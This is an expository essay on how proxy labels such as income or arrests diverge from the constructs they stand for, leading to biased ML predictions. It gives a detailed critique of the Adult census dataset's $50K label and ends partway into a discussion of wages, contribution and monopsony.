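# The construct gap in machine-learning labels: how using income or past decisions as a measure of merit produces biased predictions

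## What a label measures: constructs, proxies and the gap between them

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from past cases with recorded outcomes. Each case has features, such as a person's age, schooling and occupation, and a label (or "target variable"), which is the outcome the program should learn to predict. During training, the program adjusts its internal settings to match its predictions to the labels as closely as possible. Developers then judge the model by its accuracy on further labelled cases. Hospitals use such models to pick patients for extra care, and employers use them to sort job applications.

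Training and testing a model on a label does not show whether the label measures the right thing. A hospital wants to know who needs care and an employer wants to know who would do the job well, but no database records either quality directly. Social scientists call such a quality a construct, meaning an abstraction that matters to a theory or a decision and that people can only infer from what they observe. Developers therefore train on a proxy label, which is something they can record in place of the construct, such as spending or a past hiring decision. The construct gap is the difference between what the label records and the construct. When the gap is wider for one group than for another, the label is biased, and a model can predict it accurately while treating the disadvantaged group unfairly.

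### Income as a measure of socioeconomic status

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) uses socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to other people, to explain the problem. A researcher can use a person's recorded income to measure their status. Let s be the person's status, i their actual income and î their recorded income. Using î as a measure of s assumes that status is the same thing as income (s = i) and that income was measured accurately (î = i). Either assumption can be false even if the other is true.

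Income understates the status of an artist with a fortune and low earnings, and of students from rich families, who often have low incomes but good access to healthcare. The shape of the relationship between income and status is also an assumption. A researcher could equally propose i = 4s², where i is income and s is status. Doubling income would then raise status by about 41 per cent, instead of the 100 per cent expected if the two were proportional.

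Britain's Universal Credit benefits system reasonably took claimants' income into account but measured it incorrectly, in a case that Jacobs and Wallach take from Human Rights Watch. The system added up a claimant's wages over rolling monthly periods that started from the date of the claim. Someone who received a monthly salary of £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result.

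Income labels are common in machine learning. The Adult census dataset, a standard benchmark in fairness research, labels each person by whether they earn more than $50K.

### One problem, several names

"Construct gap" is not a standard term, and papers define its scope differently. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) applies it to any mismatch between an observed outcome and the construct of interest. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) reserves it for a mismatch of definitions, such as when a hospital wants to measure need but records cost. It lists measurement error that differs by group and the prejudices of human labellers as separate problems. The broad sense is more convenient for most purposes, because a model learns all three in the same way.

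Other authors use different terms for the construct gap. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) call it "target variable bias" in *Ground(less) Truth*. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish a "construct space" of meaningful but unobservable variables from the "observed space" of the data. A psychologist would say that the label lacks construct validity, meaning that evidence and theory do not support reading it as a measure of the construct. "Label bias" is a narrower term for a construct gap whose average size or direction differs between groups.

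### The gap as a formula

Write Y* for the construct, Y for the label, x for a person's features and g for the person's group. Among people in group g with features x, the average label is

E[Y | x, g] = E[Y* | x, g] + d(x, g)

where d(x, g) is the construct gap. The equation assumes nothing, since d is just the name of the difference. Its value lies in the left-hand side, which is what a model learns. With plenty of data and a standard training objective such as squared error, a flexible model's scores approach the average label for each kind of person. The model therefore learns the construct plus the gap, and nothing in the training data separates the two.

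Suppose that d is −0.10 for everybody. Every score comes out a tenth too low, but anyone who ought to rank above someone else still does, and an employer who interviews the top fifty applicants invites the same fifty. (A fixed pass mark is another matter. With the mark at 0.50, everyone whose true value lies between 0.50 and 0.60 now fails.)

Now let d be 0 for group A and −0.10 for group B. An applicant from A with a true value of 0.60 scores 0.60, while an applicant from B with a true value of 0.65 scores 0.55 and ranks lower. The order within each group stays the same, but each applicant from B ranks below every applicant from A whose true value is less than 0.10 lower.

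Deleting the group column does not help much. A model without g learns an average over the groups:

E[Y | x] = E[Y* | x] + Σ P(g | x) d(x, g)

The prediction for a person with features x includes each group's gap between the label and the construct, weighted by the probability that someone with those features belongs to that group. If x includes a postcode or college that nearly always reveals the group, the prediction includes almost all of that group's gap.

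Li and colleagues define label bias a little differently, as a difference between groups in the probability that label and construct agree. This definition captures the frequency of errors but not their direction, which also matters. If a label wrongly fails 10 per cent of group B and wrongly passes 10 per cent of group A, it agrees with the construct 90 per cent of the time in both groups, yet every error favours A. Li and colleagues are surely right that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, because the formula contains the construct, Y*, which nobody recorded.

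### Where the gap comes from

Random error is the most familiar source of the gap. Anyone who measures a person's height with a ruler will be slightly off each time, but if the errors don't tend in either direction, the average of many readings approaches the true height. Labels can rarely be averaged this way, because most people in a dataset have only one. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites a result by Gruber and colleagues that training on error-prone labels produces systematic bias even when the individual errors are unsystematic.

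This can happen, for example, when a yes-or-no label is flipped at random for one person in ten. If p is the true chance of a yes, the recorded chance is 0.1 + 0.8p, so the difference between the recorded and true chances is d = 0.1 − 0.2p. A group in which 70 per cent truly have the quality is recorded at 66 per cent, and a group in which 30 per cent have it is recorded at 34 per cent. The groups stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 32.

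Measurement error does more damage when it differs by group. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which men and women both overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. Li and colleagues report that pulse oximeters, which read blood oxygen through a fingertip, missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. In such cases the label is meant to measure the right quantity, and better instruments would close the gap.

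More accurate measurement can't fix a label that omits part of the construct or includes something outside it. COMPAS, a risk score used in the US justice system, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That omits crimes that never lead to an arrest and includes false arrests, however carefully the police keep their records. According to Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims but used any inaccuracy in a claim as its outcome, which included honest mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child abuse hotline where the model predicted whether the authorities would later remove the child from home. Some children are at risk but need a different kind of help, and they are labeled safe. Health spending has a similar flaw as a measure of medical need, because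 it also depends on access to care.

The hardest case is a construct with no agreed definition. Li and colleagues mention the "successful student", whom colleges tend to identify by grades because they lack a better measure. Merit is at least as disputed. Such a construct has no single Y*, so d has no value until somebody chooses a definition, and different definitions give different gaps. Jacobs and Wallach call such constructs "essentially contested". They think measurement is still possible, but they want developers to state which definition they have adopted, since the choice is a value judgment.

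A single label can have all of these problems at once. A hiring committee's past decisions reflect mistakes, perhaps prejudice, and the committee's own idea of what "qualified" means.

### Testing whether a label measures the construct

Social scientists have spent decades working out how to check measurements of things that can't be observed directly. Jacobs and Wallach organize this work into seven aspects of construct validity and add reliability, the requirement that repeated measurements agree. They stress that validity is a matter of degree and that no single check settles it. Some of the checks apply more directly to labels than others.

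Checking a measure's reliability reveals random error. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although teaching ability does not change that fast.

A label has content validity if it covers the whole construct and nothing else. Checking this takes thought more than data, and the arrest label fails the check. Convergent validity means agreement with other, already validated measures of the same construct, but such agreement can mislead. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, and this would not show that any of them measure crime. A measure has predictive validity if it is related to variables that theory connects to the construct but that are not part of the measure itself. The useful test for label bias is whether people with equal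 scores have similar results on such an outside variable, whichever group they belong to.

A measurement has discriminant validity if it has not picked up some other construct. Coston turned this criterion into a statistical test. The analyst names one or more acceptable outcomes and one that the model should not predict, such as race. The analyst then rescales the model's scores separately for each outcome and compares the prediction errors. The model passes only if it predicts the acceptable outcomes better than the forbidden one, by a margin that chance would rarely produce.

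Coston applied the test to a model that predicts first-year law school grades from admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The model's scores correlated 0.22 with the first-year grades it was trained on, 0.29 with passing the bar exam, and 0.39 with being white. It passed the test for gender but not for race. A second version, built to hide race, did not pass either, even though its scores correlated less with being white (0.10) than with first-year grades (0.16).

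A failure to pass the test is inconclusive by design, since the sample may just have been too small, and 93 per cent of the people in the data were white. The test also relies on the assumption that grades and bar results reflect the real aim better than race does.

The last check concerns how a measurement is used. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick objected to the traditional division of validity into content, criterion and construct validity. He argued for a unified concept that also includes the values a score implies and the social consequences of using it. On this view, nobody can declare a measurement valid without considering its use. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a wheelchair user whose standing height may be measured accurately but is still the wrong number for setting the height of a kitchen counter. Consequences can also alter the measurement itself. Once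 school districts began to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers had reason to teach to the test, and the scores became less informative about teaching. Not all specialists count consequences as part of validity, but they need to be examined either way when a label will decide who gets a job or a loan.

### A perfect model that misses a quarter of the qualified

Developers usually check for unfairness with statistical criteria, three of which matter here. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, meaning that the model finds the same share of positive cases in each group. Calibration requires that people with the same score have the recorded outcome at the same rate, whatever their group.

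In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 400 are truly qualified. The label marks all 400 as qualified in A but only 300 in B, perhaps because past assessors overlooked the other 100, and it marks no unqualified person as qualified. In the notation above, the average gap is 0 in A and −0.10 in B. A model then reproduces the label without error.

| | Group A | Group B |
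|---|---|---|
| Truly qualified | 400 | 400 |
| Qualified according to the label | 400 | 300 |
| People the model selects | 400 | 300 |
| Share of labelled positives it finds | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the truly qualified it finds | 100% | 75% |
| Truly qualified among those it rejects | 0 of 600 | 100 of 700 |

The model predicts the label perfectly. Measured against the label, it satisfies equal opportunity, with a true positive rate of 100 per cent in both groups, and it is calibrated, because everyone it selects has the positive label and nobody it rejects does. Measured against the construct, it rejects a quarter of the qualified people in B and none in A. One in seven of the people it rejects in B is qualified, compared with none in A.

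As *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out, calibration and similar criteria are defined by the "true" labels, on the assumption that these represent what the developer wants. Demographic parity does not use the label, and it is violated here, with selection rates of 40 and 30 per cent. But it would be violated in the same way if B really had only 300 qualified people, so it cannot show whether the label is at fault. Enforcing parity would also correct little of the error. If the developer selects another hundred people from B, the label does not indicate which hundred to choose, and a random draw from the remaining 700 would find about 14 of the qualified people the label missed.

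Both sides of the field's best-known dispute also overlooked this gap. Journalists found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and its maker replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Jacobs and Wallach read this as a dispute about what fairness is. But both sides used arrests to measure reoffending, and neither fairness criterion accounts for the difference between being arrested and committing an offence.

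### How past decisions distort the label

Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from earlier work on child welfare in which people imagine that a model predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what worries would remain. The model above does predict its proxy perfectly. Its remaining fault is what they call outcome measurement error, a systematic difference between the target and the proxy that can arise in any prediction task.

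Their main contribution is a causal diagram that adds four more routes by which a proxy label can diverge from the aim. The diagram connects the features available to the model, the context available only to a human decision-maker, the decision, the true target and the recorded proxy. All four routes pass through the decision, and they matter where decisions affect the outcome later used to train the model.

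Intervention effects occur because decisions change outcomes. If a school tutors struggling pupils and they pass, a model trained on the records will underestimate the risk that such pupils would fail without help. Selective labels occur because some outcomes exist only after a particular decision. A court can observe whether defendants it released on bail are arrested again, but not whether those it kept in jail would have been. Selection bias arises when recorded features or unrecorded context influenced past decisions, so that some groups are scarce among the people with observed outcomes. Confounding arises when something absent from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. A doctor may have acted on a test result missing from the patient's file, and adjusting statistically for what is in the file cannot fully correct for that.

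The formula assumes everyone has a label, but an employer has performance ratings only for the people it hired. A model trained on those ratings learns E[Y | x, g, hired], which can differ from the average for all applicants with the same x and g, even when the ratings are fair.

Guerdan and colleagues conclude that developers build both a measurement model, which describes how the available data approximate the target, and a prediction model, which estimates that approximation from the features. Accuracy on held-out data tests only the prediction model, and the measurement model is often just the unstated assumption that Y = Y*. They reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of AI. Of these, 66 treated proxy and target as equivalent, and only one of the other six examined measurement error in the label.

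### Ignorance or convenience

Developers often leave the measurement model unstated. Jacobs and Wallach attribute this to developers' training, since measurement modelling has not traditionally been part of computer science. Mussgnug, in *AI Operationalism*, argues that ignorance cannot fully explain this, because equating a concept with its measure is also useful to the people who do it.

Mussgnug's example is poverty prediction. In 2015 Blumenstock and colleagues used mobile phone records from Rwanda to predict a wealth index, which they had built from a phone survey of about 900 subscribers. Their district-level estimates had a correlation of 0.916 with official survey data, and they described the work throughout as predicting poverty. The wealth index has since become the usual target in this research. It counts possessions such as a television or a car, which change little when someone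 suddenly loses their livelihood, even though phone and satellite data are promoted as a way to get fresh figures between surveys. Development agencies make comparatively little use of the index. Mussgnug argues that modellers favour it because the data are freely available and because possessions are easier to predict from phone records and satellite images than income or consumption. Calling the index "poverty" then makes the result look relevant to policy.

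Mussgnug claims only that the usefulness of equating a measure with the concept it stands for helps to explain why the practice persists. This is not an accusation that researchers set out to mislead, and Mussgnug expressly denies that the practice results from extensive strategic deliberation. Two observations support the claim about usefulness. First, the practice seems most common where the measure is convenient but its relevance is doubtful, and rarer where researchers predict established poverty measures. Second, researchers who wanted to avoid conceptual debates could simply write "predicting the wealth index", and experienced researchers would have to be remarkably naive not to know the difference.

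The first ground is supported by examples, not a count. The second leaves out habit as a reason for choosing a target. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they often adopted a target because earlier projects had used it. One proposed predicting whether students' college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other admissions teams did the same.

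The data scientists interviewed worried about validity, though they did not use the word. One objected to using length of stay in an emergency department to measure how sick a patient is, because staffing and crowding also affect it. But they were more willing to compromise on validity than on other standards. Several had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance, and one would not proceed with a project whose model scored below 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is chance. Another began with heart disease as the measure of diabetic complications, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. The sample is small and came from the researchers' own professional networks, so it cannot show how common such choices are. But the interviews suggest that teaching measurement theory would not be enough, since these data scientists could often see the gap but could put a number only on predictive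 accuracy.

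## The "earns more than $50K" label in the Adult census dataset

The most widely used income label in fairness research comes from the US Census Bureau's Current Population Survey, an employment survey that supplies the official unemployment figures. The Bureau interviews about 60,000 households each month and collects further information in a yearly supplement. Barry Becker of Silicon Graphics extracted records from the 1994 supplement, and in 1996 he and Ronny Kohavi donated them to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets. The dataset's page there, *Adult* (1996), lists 48,842 rows, each describing one person by 14 attributes that include age, education, occupation, marital status, race and sex. The task is to predict whether the person's income exceeds $50,000 a year.

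Becker and Kohavi meant the dataset as a test for learning algorithms in general. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) report that the earliest fairness paper they could find that used it was published in 2009 by Calders and colleagues, who chose it partly because it records sensitive attributes. A 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues made it popular, and the main fairness software packages now include it as a standard example. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found Adult in 118 of them, followed by COMPAS in 81. They suggest that researchers kept using these datasets because they became well known early, and familiar benchmarks at least reassure readers that the data was not invented to suit the method.

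### Whose income the label records

The Adult label was probably based on adjusted gross income, although the dataset's page describes it only as a person's income and papers that use the dataset usually repeat this. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000) page, which documents a related dataset, says that the original Adult label came from "adjusted gross income", whereas its own label comes from the "total person income" field. Kohavi helped to create both datasets, which makes this account more credible. It is also consistent with the rule that Becker used to extract the Adult records, which kept people over 16 who worked at least some hours and had an adjusted gross income above $100.

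The label is based on adjusted gross income, a tax measure, rather than on wages alone. Adjusted gross income is taxable income from all sources, such as wages, dividends, rent and capital gains, minus certain items such as alimony paid and some pension contributions. Interviewers did not ask people for this figure. According to IPUMS CPS, which distributes the survey's data, the Census Bureau estimates it with a model that simulates people's tax returns.

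For married couples, the simulated figure may combine two people's incomes. Lin (2022), in *Methods and Assumptions of the CPS ASEC Tax Model*, explains that the model treats every married couple as filing jointly, adds the spouses' incomes together and attaches the total to one "main filer". Suppose a husband earns $30,000 and his wife earns $28,000. If the husband is the main filer, his record shows $58,000 and he is counted as earning more than $50,000, although neither spouse does. The wife's record shows no adjusted gross income, so Becker's $100 minimum would remove her from the dataset.

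Lin describes a version of the model that the Bureau introduced in 2004, so the 1994 version may have treated couples differently. But Adult looks much as one would expect if the 1994 version treated them the same way. Salimi, Gehrke and Suciu (2018) noticed in *Bias in OLAP Queries* that the dataset contains more married men than married women. Women are also underrepresented overall. In Fairlearn's *GridSearch with Census Data*, a software tutorial that uses Adult, they make up 6,537 of the 19,537 people in the test set, or about a third. Women were close to half of the American workforce in 1994.

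The error would matter most for research on gender, which is one of the dataset's main uses. About 30 per cent of the men in Adult and 11 per cent of the women have the high-income label. When Salimi and colleagues adjusted for related attributes, their estimates became 25 per cent for men and 23 per cent for women, and marital status accounted for most of the change. They concluded that nobody should use Adult to study gender discrimination, because a joint filer's income could be that of the whole household.

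That advice seems right, though joint filing is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The sister dataset records each person's own income, and *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that 10.0 per cent of men and 2.5 per cent of women in it have incomes above $50,000. Some of that difference reflects who had a job, since the sister dataset includes people who did not work, but the difference is still too large to attribute to the tax model.

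The simulated figures are also rough for other reasons. Lin compared modelled incomes with tax records for 2020 and found that, among people with incomes up to $200,000, the model accounted for about 48 per cent of the variation. Fabris and colleagues add that people tend to under-report their income in household surveys. Even if every figure were exact, the label would exclude unpaid work and untaxed benefits such as employer health insurance, and it would put a person with $51,000 in the same class as a millionaire.

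### Higher accuracy for the groups with lower incomes

The published dataset contains only the yes-or-no label, so nobody could test a different cut-off. Ding and colleagues solved this by rebuilding the dataset from the original survey. They searched more than 400 variables for the ones Becker had used. With two exceptions, they accepted a variable only if every row in Adult had an exact match in the survey. The rebuilt dataset has 49,531 rows and gives each person's income in dollars.

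The cut-off was high. In the rebuilt data, the median income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. This raises a model's accuracy for both groups. When Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple standard model, on Adult, it was right about 85 per cent of people overall, but about 91.4 per cent of Black people and 92.7 per cent of women. Models more often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups, so a reader could take this as good news.

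A model's higher accuracy on some groups mostly reflects how rare the positive label is in those groups. A program that answered "no" for everybody would be correct for 88 per cent of the Black people in the dataset. The table compares each group's accuracy with that of such a program. The figures for men come from *FairTest* (2015), which reports that 70 per cent of them fall below the cut-off, and from the Fairlearn tutorial, which trains the same kind of model.

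| Group | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Accuracy of logistic regression | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% | 9 points |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% | 3.4 points |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% | 3.7 points |
| Men | 70% | 81.5% | 11.5 points |

By this measure, the model has learned about three times as much about men as about women. Accuracy also doesn't show which people the model misclassifies. On the rebuilt 1994 data, a stronger model correctly identified 58.0 per cent of the White people with incomes above $50,000, but only 46.5 per cent of the Black people above that level. Out of 100 Black people in the data, about 12 are above the cut-off, and the model misses six or seven of them. It could still classify 93 of the 100 correctly, even though the six or seven it missed would have grounds for complaint if its predictions decided who received a loan.

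### What happens when the threshold moves

Because their data gave incomes in dollars, Ding and colleagues could test how much findings about Adult depend on the $50,000 cut-off. They moved the cut-off in steps from about $6,000 to $70,000, trained a new model at each step, and measured its accuracy and its violations of demographic parity and equal opportunity. All three measures varied substantially with the cut-off.

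Some of this follows from arithmetic. A model that predicted the label perfectly would select White and Black people at rates that differ by

gap(t) = P(income > t | White) − P(income > t | Black)

where t is the cut-off. If t is close to zero, nearly everyone in both groups is above it and the gap is close to zero. If t is a million dollars, hardly anyone is above it and the gap is again close to zero. The gap is widest somewhere in between. At $50,000 it is about 13 points, because 25 per cent of White people and 12 per cent of Black people in Adult are above the line. A researcher who reports the size of a demographic parity violation on Adult is therefore partly reporting where Becker and Kohavi drew the line. *FETA* (2022), a paper on fairness in neural networks, sets its cut-off at $30,000 for this reason, since the experiments had shown the most severe unfairness around there.

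In the second half of the experiment, Ding and colleagues tried three methods for making models fairer, one of each common type. The first, from the 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues, transforms the data before training so that the groups are harder to tell apart. The second builds the fairness requirement into the training. The third leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own pass mark.

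How well each method worked depended on the income cut-off. Achieving demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more when the cut-off was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. Enforcing demographic parity during training also led to steadily larger violations of equal opportunity as the cut-off rose. At the highest cut-offs, so few people had the positive label that the estimates for equal opportunity were too uncertain to compare the methods.

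The researchers tuned the data-transforming method at the $50,000 threshold and kept those settings throughout, so some of its poor performance at other thresholds may be due to tuning. This weakens the result slightly, but the other two methods ran on default settings and their results varied too.

The experiment weakens the case for treating the label as a measure of anything beyond income. If the label measured creditworthiness or merit, there should be a reason why that quality begins at $50,000 rather than $30,000. The dataset's documentation contains no such reason, and the choice of threshold changes the findings.

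### Loans, credit cards and "favourable" outcomes

Few organisations need to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Fabris and colleagues call the prediction task "contrived" and think its social utility is limited. Researchers often imagine a decision to make their experiments look realistic, and then have to use the label to represent whatever that decision requires.

The tutorial for Fairlearn, a free software package for measuring and reducing unfairness, asks the reader to "pretend" that the label records whether each person repaid a loan. It trains a model without the sex column and finds that the model would offer loans to men at three times the rate for women. It then uses the package to reduce the difference.

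The construct in a lending decision is whether the applicant would repay this loan. Income is relevant to that, but so are the size of the loan, the applicant's other debts and their record of paying bills. Treating the income label as a record of repayment would imply that three in four borrowers defaulted, including 89 per cent of the women. Suppose that 90 per cent of both men and women would repay. The average construct gap is then 0.30 − 0.90 = −0.60 for men and 0.11 − 0.90 = −0.79 for women. The label understates both groups' repayment rates, but women's by 19 percentage points more, and this difference comes entirely from the choice of label.

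The tutorial still serves its purpose of teaching people how to run the software. But readers may take its conclusion about lending seriously, even though the model learned only to predict income.

Unlike Adult, the German Credit dataset has a real repayment label, which records whether borrowers at a German bank in the 1970s paid every instalment on time. Fabris and colleagues found the dataset in 35 of the articles they surveyed. But it covers only people whom the bank had approved, and it gives single men the same code as women who were married, separated or divorced, so researchers cannot reliably recover a borrower's sex. Adult records sex but not repayment, so neither dataset gives researchers both variables for studying gender and lending.

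A UK government demonstration uses the Adult label to target customers for a premium credit card. Income is more relevant here, since a bank may well want customers with money to spend. But it is still an imperfect measure of who would want the card or earn the bank a profit by using it, and the bank would need to decide whether to use the customer's own income or the household's.

*Few-Shot Fairness* (2024), which tests language models as classifiers, justifies the dataset by a longer list of uses, including assessing creditworthiness, setting insurance premiums and designing welfare programmes. These uses need different constructs. An insurer wants to know how much a customer is likely to claim, which income does not measure. A welfare agency wants to know who is in need, and household income may be a better measure of that than individual income. But the Adult label groups everyone from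 $100 to $50,000 together, so it can't separate a destitute applicant from a comfortable one.

The welfare example also shows why it is a mistake to call one label favourable before knowing how the prediction will be used. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (2022), which proposes a way of certifying AI systems as fair, lists an income above $50,000 as the "favourable outcome" in Adult. But a prediction of high income helps a person only if someone grants a benefit because of it, and a welfare applicant would prefer the opposite prediction. Reversing the favourable class also changes the results, since a model could satisfy equal opportunity for people who earn above $50,000 and violate it for people who earn less.

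The same paper shows how easily the label can be mistaken for a record of someone's decision. It finds that the data favour married people and suggests that people at the time may have considered them more stable and "a safer bet". That would make sense if the label recorded a lender's or employer's decision, but it records income, so a more likely explanation is that two spouses' earnings were added together.

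### Comparing methods rather than people

Researchers can reasonably reply that they use Adult to compare methods, which requires only that the label come from real data and differ between groups. The experiments are not meant to explain inequality, and nobody will grant a loan based on them. Ding and colleagues defend their own replacement datasets in this way, explicitly distinguishing between using census data to test algorithms and using it to study society.

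The reply works for some questions. Whether a method equalises the selection rates of two groups depends only on the method and the data, whatever the label means. Some comparisons between methods are also clear-cut. On 2018 census data for the whole United States, a standard model selected White people more often than Black people by 17.7 percentage points, with an accuracy of 81.7 per cent. Giving each group its own pass mark reduced the difference to 0.3 points and the accuracy to 79.2 per cent. The data-transforming method did worse on both measures, reducing the difference only to 16.6 points and the accuracy to 78.7 per cent.

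Adult is less useful for measuring how large an effect is, which is often what people want to know. The threshold experiment shows that the accuracy lost by imposing fairness differs between cut-offs of $50,000 and $25,000. Ding and colleagues also found that, with the cut-off held fixed, separate pass marks reduced accuracy by less than one point in some states and by close to five in others. A finding that fairness reduces accuracy only slightly on Adult may therefore not hold for another dataset, or even for Adult with another cut-off.

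Every comparison of this kind counts a departure from the recorded label as a mistake, so errors in the label can distort estimates of how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fairer. If Adult credits some husbands with their wives' earnings, a method that predicts fewer high incomes among married men will be scored as less accurate even as its predictions move closer to what those men earned.

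### ACSIncome, the proposed replacement

Ding and colleagues proposed ACSIncome as a successor to Adult. It uses the American Community Survey, which about 3.5 million households a year are legally required to answer. The 2018 version has 1,664,500 records, and researchers can choose among fifty states, Puerto Rico and five years of data. They can also change the income cut-off using the accompanying software, folktables.

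The ACSIncome label comes from the survey's "total person's income", so it describes an individual and does not depend on a simulated tax return. This is an important improvement because it removes the problem with married couples. The dataset's designers deliberately kept the $50,000 cut-off so that ACSIncome could replace Adult directly. The label still records only income, so a researcher who treats it as a record of loan repayment has the same problem as before.

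The $50,000 threshold also means different things in different places and years. *Smallset Timelines* (2022), which studies how choices in preparing data affect results, found median incomes of $31,100 in Utah, $36,000 in California and $45,000 in Connecticut in 2015 records after the standard filters. An income of $50,000 was therefore close to the median in Connecticut but well above it in Utah.

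Inflation has the same effect over time. Fifty thousand dollars in 1994 had the buying power of about $85,000 in 2018. In Adult, 24 per cent of people earned more than $50,000, compared with 37 per cent in the 2018 version of ACSIncome.

In one of the best-known results in *Retiring Adult*, a model trained on the 2018 data correctly identified 66.5 per cent of the White people who earned above the cut-off and 51.7 per cent of the Black people who did. The gap of 14.8 points was wider than the 11.5 points in the 1994 data, although the newer dataset was more than thirty times as large. The paper concludes that more data and the passage of time do not automatically reduce such disparities. Social inequality persists in the data, and incomes can't be predicted perfectly from these attributes, so any model will misclassify some people.

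The conclusion is sound within its limits, but we can't tell from the two numbers that the problem got worse. The survey, the definition of income and the inflation-adjusted value of the cut-off all changed between them, and the threshold experiment had already shown that such gaps depend on the cut-off.

### Current use

Researchers still use Adult. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark for fairness research, calls the newer census data "the improved version of Adult" but includes Adult anyway to match earlier work. Studies often use both datasets. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) tests its method on Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and on Californian records from ACSIncome, with marital status as the sensitive attribute. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups* (2025), a study of how anonymising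 data affects fairness, is more directly influenced by the threshold experiment. It uses the rebuilt version of Adult, sets the income cut-off at the median by default, and checks how the results change when the cut-off moves.

These examples show that both datasets are still used, but not how widely, and the count by Fabris and colleagues ends in June 2021. The original label also appears in newer kinds of research. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to test programs written by AI. The paper bases its choice of protected attributes on discrimination law, including the US Equal Pay Act of 1963. That law concerns what an employer pays men and women for equal work, but the Adult label doesn't record an employer's decision, and often doesn't record one person's pay.

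## The pay gap inside the label: do earnings measure contribution or desert?

A dataset that recorded each person's own exact pay would avoid Adult's confusion over whose income the label records, but it would still contain large pay gaps between men and women and between racial groups. Whether those gaps make the label biased depends on the construct the label is meant to measure. If a shop wants to know what people can afford, pay is a close measure. If the label is meant to measure economic contribution, it is biased when two groups contribute equally and one is paid less. If it is meant to measure desert, meaning what people ought to receive, it could be biased even when pay matches contribution exactly.

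The newest annual figures for the United States come from the Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* (2026). *Amid Rising Costs* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that women who worked full time all year earned 84 cents in 2025 for every dollar that men earned. The ratio was 82.7 per cent in 2023 and 80.9 per cent in 2024, according to the Census Bureau's previous report. Women's work probably did not become nearly 4 per cent more valuable relative to men's in one year. Sampling error and changes in who works full time are likelier causes of the rise, and neither has much to do with contribution.

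The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) reports pay by race as well as sex. The table gives the median weekly earnings of full-time employees in 2025, with each median as a percentage of the White male median in brackets.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | $1,354 (100%) | $1,108 (82%) |
| Black | $1,039 (77%) | $942 (70%) |
| Hispanic | $1,003 (74%) | $889 (66%) |
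| Asian | $1,780 (131%) | $1,395 (103%) |

These figures leave out the self-employed and anyone without a full-time job, which matters a good deal for comparisons by race. Among full-time employees of both sexes, the median Black worker earned 80 per cent as much as the median White worker. Household incomes differ far more. *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way* (Rugaber, 2026) gives medians of $59,980 for Black households and $96,710 for White households, a ratio of 62 per cent. Household income also depends on how many people in the home have jobs and on what they receive from investments and benefits.

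### When a wage equals a worker's contribution

Economists usually measure a worker's contribution by marginal revenue product (MRP), the extra revenue an employer gains by hiring one more worker while everything else stays the same. Suppose one more baker lets a bakery sell 80 more loaves a day, each for $3 more than its ingredients cost. The baker's MRP is $240 a day. If the bakery pays $200, a rival can offer $210 and still profit, and a third bakery can outbid the rival. If the wage goes above $240, bakeries lose money on the last baker they hired and cut back. With enough competition, the wage settles at $240.

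The American economist John Bates Clark built a theory of income on this reasoning in *The Distribution of Wealth* (1908, first published in 1899). He set out to show that a natural law governs incomes and that this law, "if it worked without friction", would give each agent of production the wealth that agent creates. That condition is hard to meet, because employers must compete for the same workers and be able to tell what each worker adds, and workers must know about other jobs and be able to take them.

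When competition for workers is weak, employers have what economists call monopsony power. Let L be the number of workers a firm employs, R(L) its revenue, and w(L) the wage it must offer to attract that many. Its profit is

R(L) − w(L)L

To hire one more person, the firm has to raise the wage slightly, and it then pays the higher wage to its existing workers too. Profit is greatest when the extra revenue just covers both costs:

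MRP = w + L(dw/dL) = w(1 + 1/e)

Here e is the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, the percentage by which its workforce would grow if it raised pay by 1 per cent. Rearranging gives

w = MRP × e/(1 + e)

With e = 4, a worker receives 80 per cent of marginal product, so the baker who adds $240 a day earns $192. As e grows, the wage approaches the full $240, the competitive wage.

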